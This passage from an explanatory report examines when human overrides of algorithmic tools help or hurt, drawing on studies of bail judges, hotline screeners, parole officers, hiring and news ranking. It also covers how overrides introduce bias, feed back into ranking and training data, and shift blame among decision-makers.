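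The longer paper also estimates that the tool on its own would have sent investigators for 66 per cent of calls involving Black children and 51 per cent of the rest, a gap of 15 points. The screeners' actual rates were 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of nine points, about the same as before the county introduced the tool. The smaller gap does not by itself show that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, because the true risk in calls that nobody investigated is unknown.

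### Why both studies can be right

The bail and hotline studies measured different things, which may be why the first seems to show that people are bad at overriding software and the second that they are good at it. The hotline study tested whether screeners overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong, which can be true even if most of their overrides are mistakes.

Suppose the tool flags 100 calls and ten of the flags are wrong. If screeners override 43 per cent of the wrong flags, as in the 2020 paper, and 33 per cent of the correct ones, they make about four good overrides and 30 bad ones. Accuracy is then about 65 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the tool alone, even though the screeners were better than chance at spotting wrong flags. This calculation is unfair to the screeners because it assumes that the county should investigate every correctly calculated flag, when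 a caller may have said something that made a visit unnecessary. But it shows that we can't tell from the 66 and 57 per cent figures whether overrides helped overall.

The errors were also of different kinds. When the database was at fault, the screeners could open the family's records and see the earlier investigations that the score had missed, and many of them had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. With an ordinary prediction error, such as a low score for a defendant who later misses court, there may be nothing in the file to reveal the mistake. The judges had little else to go on, because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

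Both results fit the idea that overrides help when people have relevant information the software lacks and know how to use it. Most of the judges either had too little of that information or gave weight to the wrong parts of it.

### Parole officers who changed the level of supervision

The result of a study of parole in Georgia is harder to interpret, although it appears to show overrides working well. The state scored people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialized supervision. Parole officers could choose a stricter or looser level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people who left prison between 2013 and 2015 with scores next to a boundary between levels. Powell worked for the state department that supervised them.

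Officers changed the recommended supervision level for 26 per cent of these people. Those who got stricter supervision than the software recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Looser supervision made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers were good at identifying people who needed more attention and could safely spend less effort on others.

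The first conclusion does not follow, because stricter supervision might reduce arrests no matter who receives it, and officers would then get the same result by choosing people at random. The bail study avoids this problem by comparing judges and software at the same release rate. The equivalent here would be to give the same amount of extra supervision to people the software chose and compare arrests.

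Officers also chose whom to supervise more strictly, so the two groups differed from the start. Assamidanov and Powell argue that this strengthens their result, because officers tended to be stricter with people who had committed violent offences and whom they presumably expected to reoffend. But the people under stricter supervision were also slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies and drug offences, which usually means a lower risk of another arrest. Controlling for all the available background factors reduces the estimated effect from 7.4 to 5.2 points, so some of the original estimate reflects whom the officers picked. The finding on looser supervision has the same weakness, since officers may have relaxed the rules for people who would have done well anyway.

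### A hundred experiments on people working with AI

Experiments can avoid missing outcomes by using questions with known answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so nearly all allowed override.

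In the meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful", people who worked with AI did better than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and around 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. A manager who compares staff with and without the software will therefore usually see an improvement, and may not learn that the software would have done better by itself.

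The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, letting people decide made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
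|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, accuracy was four points lower with a person involved than with the AI alone. If people had changed a fifth of the AI's answers, the formula implies that 40 per cent of their changes were right. That is better than the 27 per cent expected from random changes, but still too low to help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software.

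*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiments understate how well people can do. Only ten of the 74 papers in the analysis had any condition in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Combinations of people and AI tended to beat the better of the two in those conditions (g = 0.12) and to fall short in the others (g = −0.17). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the paper calls the evidence tentative. The idea makes sense, though, because a person can't learn when to distrust a system without finding out when it was wrong. A bail judge who jails someone never finds out how that person would have behaved if released, so the selective labels problem affects judges as well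 as researchers.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports an analysis in which AI agents found and summarized studies of generative AI, which produces text or images. As of October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so the agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of them must have tested models weaker than today's. If people add less by overriding AI as it improves, the average loss could well grow.

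People and AI can also work together without overrides. The same analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes another approach, in which researchers pooled the separate diagnoses of doctors and AI systems for more than 2,100 written cases. The pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone, because doctors and AI tended to make different mistakes. A single overconfident person does less damage with pooling than with an override, because each judgment counts for something and the software's is not completely replaced.

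### What carries over to rankings

Angelova and colleagues say their method suits decisions whose objective is "both known and well measured". The judges had such an objective by law, but someone who edits a ranking usually has several. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study in which store managers changed the orders that inventory software suggested, partly because they considered the cost of handling goods in the shop. If a researcher judged these changes only by the software's objective, some would look like mistakes.

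One can apply the accuracy formula to a ranking by treating it as a series of yes-or-no questions about which item in each pair should be higher. But even if everyone agrees on the ideal order, whether an override helps depends on how one counts. Suppose software ranks a story tenth, it belongs fourth, and an editor pins it first. The story moves above nine others, correctly for six and wrongly for three. Two-thirds of the changes are right, so by this count the override improved the list.

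Measuring exposure gives the opposite answer. The story belonged in fourth place, where the formula used earlier gives it 0.43 units of attention. In tenth it was getting 0.29, a shortfall of 0.14. In first it gets 1.00, an excess of 0.57 taken entirely from the three stories that should be above it. On this measure, the list is about four times further from the ideal than before. An editor who is right that a story deserves more attention can still do harm by moving it too far.

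People rarely agree on the ideal ranking. A story about a budget vote may deserve first place if the aim is to inform voters, but tenth if the aim is to attract clicks. Some overrides can be judged right or wrong without choosing an aim. For example, whether Megyn Kelly had lost her job was a question of fact, so Facebook could have counted how often its reviewers correctly removed a hoax and how often they removed a true story.

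The selective labels problem also applies to news. When an editor removes a story, nobody reads it, so nobody learns whether people would have found it useful. Publishers can get around this more easily than courts, by ignoring a random sample of their editors' changes and comparing the results, much as the German publisher did on its homepage. They also don't need to adjust for strictness, because an editor and an algorithm that each fill five places promote the same number of stories.

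A publisher running such a test should choose its measure before seeing the results. Suppose an editor makes ten changes. Seven lose clicks, but a panel of readers says eight made the page more informative. The publisher could report an override accuracy of 30 or 80 per cent, depending on the measure.

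## How overrides introduce bias

An override introduces bias when it favors or disadvantages a group, a source or a kind of item for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case, whether or not the reviewer intends it. Two reviewers can correct the same number of errors and introduce the same number of new ones, yet one reviewer's mistakes may affect everyone evenly while the other's fall mostly on women, small shops or people who post in a minority language.

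### Rejecting the same advice more often for one group

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 300 people from each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. Reviewers then reject some of the people it recommended and accept some it did not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended by the tool | 300 | 300 |
| Recommendations that reviewers reject | 10% (30 people) | 30% (90 people) |
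| Other applicants whom reviewers rescue | 5% (35 people) | 2% (14 people) |
| Finally selected | 305 | 224 |

The tool treated the groups equally, but after the overrides, applicants in group B were only 73 per cent as likely to be selected as those in group A. Reviewers changed 169 of the 2,000 outputs, and this overall override rate of 8.5 per cent would not raise concern.

Unequal override rates don't prove bias. If the tool judged group B less accurately, and 90 of its 300 recommendations there were wrong, the reviewers were right to reject more of them. An auditor therefore needs to know how many overrides each group had and what share of them were correct.

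Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a large experiment on this question for the European Commission (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and also decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

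Next, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair software and 477 had the generic software. The software graded each applicant overall and on each trait. The researchers told participants whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

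The participants barely followed either the fair or the generic version of the software. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the two versions equally often and afterwards rated them equally fair.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, reports the size of the biases among people who worked without software. When a man and a woman were otherwise alike, participants chose the woman about 54 per cent of the time. They were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country, and 2.8 points less likely to choose an Italian, though the second difference could be due to chance. For German participants, the two effects add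 up to about six points against an Italian applicant, while for Italian participants they nearly cancel out.

With the fair software, the advantage for women disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. With the generic software, the advantage for women became a disadvantage among male participants, and Italians also fared worse.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair software to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic software more when its recommendations matched those preferences. The evidence is better for the first claim. The preferences participants had stated beforehand affected their choices about equally with the fair software, the generic software and no software, so the fair software did not stop people from choosing the kind of applicant they liked.

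The second claim is less certain. The generic software pushed men towards male applicants more than it pushed women towards them. But the longer report contradicts itself on nationality. It says in one place that the software's preference for Germans affected Italian participants more, and in another that it affected German participants more.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that, but they are a weak guide to the size of the effect in a real bank, since participants saw only six facts about each applicant and earned a few euros.

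People may also defer more to software in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which participants' choices followed the software's bias. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which is designed to detect subconscious bias.

### Disputes between unequal parties

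Reviewers may also favour whichever side seems more powerful. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Power Echoes* with disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site where volunteers vote on whether a customer's complaint or the merchant's reply is more reasonable. They took 100 real disputes, half of which the volunteers had decided for the customer, and wrote 1,900 altered versions. Each version changed one feature that might signal power, for example by adding a threat or a reference to the platform's rules to one side's statement.

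Fifty people then judged 70 disputes each on a five-point scale. Half of them saw a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The researchers had written these suggestions from the volunteers' verdicts and reasons. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to advice they think is from AI, not the quality of a real model's advice.

Without suggestions, five of the ten signals shifted people's judgments towards the merchant. The table gives the size of each shift in standard deviations of the change in judgment.

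| Signal in the statement | Without a suggestion | With an "AI" suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offer of, or request for, compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Extra length | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | no clear effect |
| Appeal to rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Link to an outside source | no clear effect | 0.31 |

Several of these signals helped the merchant even when the customer used them. One participant said a merchant's threat seemed official, while a customer's seemed emotional. Others found technical terms credible from a merchant but thought customers used them for show.

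The suggestions more than halved the effect of threats and removed the effect of technical language. But they doubled the effect of appeals to rules and made people trust links, even though the links the researchers had added led nowhere. One participant trusted them more "given the verification by AI", but the AI had not verified them.

The reductions may be a best case because the suggestion for each dispute gave the same verdict in the original and altered versions, so the added signal could not affect it. A real model would read the altered text, and a threat or a technical term might sway it too. Suggestions with reasons that criticized the losing side raised support for customers by 9.5 points, while those with reasons that praised the winning side made no clear difference.

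The sample was small, and with ten signals tested in two groups, chance alone would produce about one false positive. The paper also reports the same test statistic for three different effects, which is inconsistent with some of its other figures, so the exact effect sizes are doubtful. Not every shift is a mistake, either. A merchant correctly citing a rule is a good reason to side with the merchant, and a merchant offering a refund is different from a customer demanding a discount.

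### Checking only some of the outputs

Power can also determine whether anyone reviews a case. Meta's cross-check lists, for example, guaranteed some accounts a reviewer. Staffing can create inequality too. Suppose software wrongly removes 100 posts in each of two languages, and reviewers correct every mistake they see. If there are enough reviewers to check 80 of those posts in one language but only 20 in the other, 20 mistakes remain in the first and 80 in the second. The software and the reviewers are equally accurate in both languages, so the difference comes entirely from staffing.

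A single reviewer's attention can also be uneven. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderators with heavy workloads focused on some kinds of violation and became less sensitive to others.

Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, analysed mathematically what happens when a system learns only from people's responses to what it has shown them. In their model, items reach people in two ways:

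chance of being seen = (1 − ε) × chance under the system's own selection + ε × chance in a random sample

Items that have little or no chance of being seen form a blind spot. When a system shows people what it predicts they will like, their responses can reveal that it overrated an item, but not that it underrated one it never showed. Similarly, moderators who review only removed posts can restore harmless ones, but they never see the harmful posts that the software left up.

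Many moderation queues instead send people the cases the software is least sure about, so nobody sees the cases where it is confident and wrong. Appeals don't solve this either, because they come from people who know how to complain and think it worthwhile. Nasraoui and Shafto describe a similar bias in ratings, where people choose when to respond and an angry customer may be more likely to do so than a satisfied one.

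A random sample finds errors in the blind spot slowly. If reviewers handle 1,000 items a day and ε, the share drawn at random, is 0.05, the sample contains 50 items. If 2 per cent of all outputs are wrong, about one of those 50 will be an error. That is enough to estimate the error rate over a few months, but reviewers will leave nearly all the errors uncorrected.

### How a pin outlasts its removal

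An override can also change the click data that the software uses next. Suppose 100,000 people view a list of ten stories, the exposure formula gives the share who notice each position, and 2 per cent of those who notice a story click on it. The tenth story then gets about 580 clicks (100,000 × 0.29 × 0.02). If an editor pins it first, it gets 2,000, and the previous leader, now second, gets about 1,260.

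The editor then removes the pin. If the software ranks stories by their clicks in the previous period, the story that was pinned stays first because it has the most clicks. Being first earns it another 2,000 clicks in the next period, which keeps it first again.

The pinned story can stay on top even if it is worse than its rivals. It only needs more clicks than the second story, which gets 1,260. A click rate of 1.3 per cent would give it 1,300 clicks and keep it above stories with a rate of 2 per cent. The software could avoid this by dividing each story's clicks by its exposure. The pinned story would then score 1,300 and the second story 2,000 (1,260 ÷ 0.63), so the better story would return to the top.

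In practice the lead usually fades, because news gets old and many feeds favour recent items. But some effects last. When the Chinese video platform boosted its celebrity sleep messages for a week, viewers' use of the app stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, measured the behaviour behind this kind of feedback. They asked people questions with correct answers, such as the number of dots in a picture, and offered two answers, one above the other. People chose the top answer 52 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent when a label called it the most popular, although the researchers had picked it at random. Their model of the choice is

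chance of choosing the top answer = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

Here r is the chance that a person picks at random, p is the chance that someone who doesn't pick at random takes the top answer whatever it says, and s is the chance that a person would prefer the top answer on its merits. Because the order was random, s averages one half, so the 59 per cent figure implies that about 18 per cent of choices went to the top answer just because it was on top and labelled popular. If nobody picks at random, a worse answer that starts on top will keep winning if more than 39 per cent of people would prefer it on its merits.

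In the study's simulations, ranking by popularity was reliable only when the quality gap between the answers was large enough. When the gap was smaller, an early lead could keep the worse answer on top. Pinning a story can give it that early lead, and a heading such as "trending" resembles the popularity label. The experiment used quiz questions with two answers and had no editor, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is on a news page.

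### Overrides as training data

A pin distorts the data about a few items, but retraining on a log of overrides can change how a system scores everything. Such a log typically records the item, the software's output and the person's decision. A developer who retrains the software to predict people's final decisions treats those decisions as correct, so the software learns the reviewers' preferences along with their expertise.

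In the hiring example, the new version would learn to select 30.5 per cent of group A and 22.4 per cent of group B. Deleting the group label from the data may not prevent this, because other facts, such as a career break or a postcode, can indicate a person's group.

Suppose the retrained tool then recommends 305 people from group A and 224 from group B. If the reviewers accept every recommendation, the override rate falls to zero and the gap remains. If they keep rejecting and rescuing people at the same rates as before, they select about 309 from group A and 172 from group B. The gap has widened, but the override rate has fallen from 8.5 to 7.4 per cent, so a manager who watched only that rate would think the tool had improved.

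The same process can correct a model when the overrides are good. In yes-or-no decisions, if more than half of the overrides are right, people's final decisions are more accurate than the software's outputs and so make better training examples. Enough restored comments like the "entrenched" one on Reddit would teach a filter to stop making that mistake.

Overrides that are accurate on average can still be less accurate for some groups. If 70 per cent of overrides are right for one group and 40 per cent for another, retraining on them may improve the software for the first group and make it worse for the second. The override log also contains only the cases that people reviewed, so retraining on it doesn't correct errors in the cases they didn't review.

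### When an override offsets a bias

Knowing whether an override has introduced bias requires comparing the result with what the software would have done alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) makes this comparison at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The company's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates chosen by software, which they can use or skip.

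The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. It divides the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so 1 means women and men had an equal chance.

| Who selected the candidates | Vacancies | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Software's top picks | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 37,070 | 0.854 |

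Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce fairer lists than either alone. But the recruiters decided when to skip the list, often because of a vacancy's difficulty or industry, so the scores of 0.813 and 0.854 come from different kinds of jobs. A comparison within the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the list is more reliable. There, the software's top picks scored 0.710, the people recruiters contacted from its list scored 0.791, and those they added through their own searches scored 0.876. The recruiters therefore reduced the software's tilt towards men both by rejecting some of its suggestions and by adding people it had left out.

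The software's skew may have come from people. It learned from candidates' replies to recruiters, so it had data only on people recruiters had chosen to contact. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it learned recruiters' habits from before September 2021, when they could still see names and photographs. They did not test this, but a model could learn reviewers' preferences from their past decisions in this way.

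A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination, because the study compares the people contacted with the whole database, not only with people qualified for each job. If many of the vacancies are for electricians, recruiters will contact more men. This problem matters less when comparing recruiters with software on the same vacancies. Fairer lists drew no fewer positive replies from candidates, so the recruiters don't seem to have reduced the imbalance by contacting unsuitable people.

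In Allegheny County, call screeners' overrides narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Among bail judges, those who chose more accurately also tended to be fairer.

The comparison also changes the interpretation of the European Commission's experiment. Participants almost certainly reduced the generic software's bias without removing it, since they followed even its strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time. However, they did not do this through skilful correction. Bankers who chose without software earned about 109 points, no better than random choice, and those with the generic software did about the same. Following the generic software would have earned them about 120, though that figure is probably too high because the software had learned from the same applicants. Near-random choices treat groups fairly equally but ignore most of the differences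 in applicants' quality.

Pinning can also offset a bias. Suppose the tenth story in the earlier example has a click rate of 3 per cent, while all the others have 2 per cent. Without a pin, it gets about 870 clicks and moves up to fourth, then gets about 1,290 and moves up to second. There it gets about 1,890 clicks, fewer than the leader's 2,000, so it stays second even though readers who notice it are 50 per cent more likely to click on it than on the leader. If an editor pins it in first place for one period, it gets 3,000 clicks and stays first after the pin is removed.

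## How override changes who is responsible

Anyone who can override a system shares responsibility for its results, whether or not they do. Researchers have measured this responsibility in several ways. Some ask people who work with a system how responsible they feel. Others ask onlookers how much they blame the person using the system, or let onlookers take away some of that person's money. A few study whether people decide differently when a recommendation might give them cover, meaning protection from blame.

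How responsible people feel, how much others blame them and how they behave may not match. A moderator may feel no responsibility for a removal and still lose their job over it, and a judge may follow a recommendation to avoid criticism that would never have come. Accountability is different from all three, since a person can feel guilty or be blamed in the newspapers without ever having to explain the decision.

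### Following or overriding, right or wrong

A person who can override a system ends up in one of four positions:

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed it | Good result, and few people ask who deserves the credit | Bad result, but the person can point to the system |
| The person overrode it | Bad result, and the person has to explain ignoring good advice | Good result, because the override was corrective |

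If blame works as the table suggests, a cautious person will follow the system even when it is no better than a coin toss. Following and overriding would then lead to equally many errors, but the person could blame the system for the errors made by following it. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy quote the legal scholar Harry Surden making this argument about judges. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score who then commits a crime, the judge has to explain going against a recorded score, so it is safer to follow the score.

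An error also has to be visible before anyone can blame a person for it. Because of the selective labels problem, a judge's mistakes stay hidden when they are too strict, and only leniency draws blame. Content moderation has a similar imbalance. A hoax that stays up can make headlines, but often only the author notices when a harmless post disappears.

### Recommendations without new information

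Albright's study of bail in Kentucky is the best evidence that protection from blame changes decisions. From March 2011 the state scored defendants from 0 to 24 with a checklist of 12 questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer described each case to a judge by telephone and could mention the risk level but not the exact score. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

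On 8 June 2011 a state law began recommending release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Judges already had the risk levels, so the new recommendations should have had no effect if recommendations matter only for the predictions they convey.

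Yet judges became much more lenient. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent.

That figure may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points, who are nearly alike, though only those below it got a recommendation. After the law took effect, being just below the boundary raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, since defendants just above the boundary had a "high risk" label and more of them had felony convictions. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is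 the estimated effect of the recommendation.

Albright then corrected for judges who had not been using the risk levels. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, where both sides received the same recommendation, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. This implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The corrected effect is

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the "high risk" label

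The label's effect lies between zero and 8.1 percentage points, so the recommendation's effect lies between 4.6 and 6.2. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14 points, so the recommendation increased lenient bail by roughly 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. These ranges don't include statistical error, which is considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law.

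A simpler check supports the result. Judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk" when a person arrested on minor charges had a score of zero. Lenient bail in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

The data record judges' decisions but not their reasons. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. Albright says in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But judges may also have complied because they took the law as a statement of what the state wanted, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Albright's examples in support of the blame explanation are anecdotes. New York judges told courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls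 for removal after a man released on low bail, against the risk assessment, killed someone.

### How cover moves a decision

A simplified version of Albright's model shows how a judge could change a decision without changing any belief about the defendant. Let p be the probability that a released defendant gets into trouble. Let b be the benefit the judge sees in releasing someone, such as sparing a person who would have behaved well from jail. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Let c be the personal cost to the judge if the release turns out to be a visible mistake. The judge releases the defendant if the benefit exceeds the expected cost:

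b > p × c, or p < b/c

With b = 1 and c = 5, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 0.20. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame and c falls to 4, the cut-off rises to 0.25. A defendant with a risk of 0.22 is now released, although the judge has learned nothing new about that person. If 100 defendants had risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.50, the judge would release 50 of them instead of 40, and about two of the extra ten would get into trouble.

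Whether this is an improvement depends on how far c was from the harm that mistakes do to the public. A judge who fears headlines may have a c of 5 when the public harm justifies only 4, and a recommendation then corrects excess caution. But judges also get cover for following bad recommendations. Suppose the software recommends jail, and ignoring it would raise c from 5 to 8. The cut-off drops to 0.125, and the judge jails a defendant whose risk they put, perhaps correctly, at 0.15. Cover therefore discourages corrective overrides as well as mistaken ones. This may still improve the results where most overrides are mistakes, as they seem to have been among the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied.

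The same reasoning applies to a moderator deciding whether to restore a post flagged by software. If keeping up a flagged post is a greater career risk than keeping up an unflagged one, the moderator will remove posts they think are probably harmless. The Kentucky evidence concerns judges, so the strength of this effect among moderators is unknown.

### Managers who wanted someone to blame

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch deliberately created cover in an online experiment. The 143 participants, all managers in German-speaking countries, each played the head of a walking-aid manufacturer and set the next year's production. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI system, gave them a sales forecast that the researchers had made bad on purpose by using a method that lags behind a growing market. Managers earned more if they corrected the forecast well.

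Anyone whose final forecast was off by more than 10 per cent would have to write a justification to the board. In half the groups, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged were exempt, however wrong it was. The researchers called these advisers "blamable".

| Adviser | Average change to the forecast | Average error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Human, not blamable | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, blamable | 2.76% | 18.40% |
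| AI, not blamable | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, blamable | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers who could blame a human adviser changed the bad forecast least and ended up with the largest errors. Being able to blame the adviser made no such difference when the adviser was an AI. Leaving the forecast unchanged saved the same amount of writing with either adviser, so laziness alone does not explain the pattern.

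The evidence is thin, though. The difference between human and AI narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the evidence that error increased under the blamable human is weaker still. The researchers also excluded 82 people who failed comprehension questions, and the group with the blamable human had only 23 managers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Managers who were more comfortable interacting with the AI made smaller changes when it was blamable, which suggests that some did treat it as a possible scapegoat.

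These results can fit with the Kentucky ones if a recommendation protects decision-makers only when they can blame another person or institution. The legislature backed the recommendation that Kentucky's judges received, while the managers with an AI had only a forecasting program to blame.

### Whether onlookers give the cover

Following an algorithm's advice offers little protection from blame if the public doesn't accept it as an excuse. Ozer and colleagues tested this in surveys of Americans with preregistered hypotheses. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge either had no advice or followed or overrode advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The judge gave probation in every version, so any difference in blame came from the advice.

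The 2,765 respondents in two samples blamed a judge who had advice from the algorithm more than one who had no advice. The increase was 9 per cent of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6 per cent when the judge overrode it, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended release, but they did not blame the judge any less.

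In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm clearly changed how much blame the judge received, compared with having no advice. A possible reason why following the algorithm offers no protection is that respondents seem to have regarded agreement as failing to do the job. Those who thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgment gave more blame, and reading that the judge had followed the algorithm made respondents more likely to think so. This explanation is tentative because the effect it explains was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most gave about 33 per cent more blame than those who trusted them least.

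Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, did find cover. In their experiment, people could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, in favour of one choice. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing each decision, and every point they spent cost the decision-maker three. They spent an average of

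- 5.41 points on people who kept everything without having had advice
- 4.34 on those who kept everything after advice to do so
- 6.12 on those who kept everything after advice to share.

Following bad advice therefore cut the punishment by a fifth, while overriding good advice raised it by 13 per cent. The source of the advice made no detectable difference. After selfish advice, for instance, evaluators spent 4.33 points if it came from AI and 4.35 if it came from a person. People who overrode selfish advice and gave to the charity were punished slightly more than those who gave without advice, although the amounts were small.

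Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, reported that people avoid blame better by delegating to a machine than to another person. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for others, an algorithm set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then add or subtract up to €4 from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them.

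After a wrong answer in the group with human delegates, people who had delegated received an average bonus of €0.83, and those who had used their own work received €0.73. In the machine group, those who had delegated received €1.30, and those who had used their own work received €0.85. Only the machine group's gap was statistically significant, but that does not show that the gaps differ between the groups. The reported tests imply that the gap was about €0.35 larger in the machine group, with a standard error of about €0.27, so chance could easily account for the difference. Delegating to a machine also earned about €0.32 extra when the answer was right, though that difference was not significant. Participants may have approved of using the machine whatever the result.

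Four vignette experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seem to show that people hold an employee more responsible for an error when the employee works with an AI, rather than treating the AI as cover. About 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful error, such as discriminating between loan applicants. The employee's teammate was either an AI system or a colleague, and the story didn't reveal which team member had caused the error. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI. The same was true when participants imagined being the employee.

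### Why the experiments disagree

Each of these four studies asked a different question.

| Study | What the person did | Compared with | What onlookers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | Released a defendant who then killed someone | A judge without advice | Gave slightly more blame or the same |
| Leib and colleagues | Kept money that could have gone to charity | The same choice without advice | Punished less for following advice, more for ignoring it |
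| Feier and colleagues | Let a machine's wrong answer count | Using their own wrong answer | Gave a larger bonus |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked in a team that made an error | A team of two people | Gave the person a larger share of responsibility |

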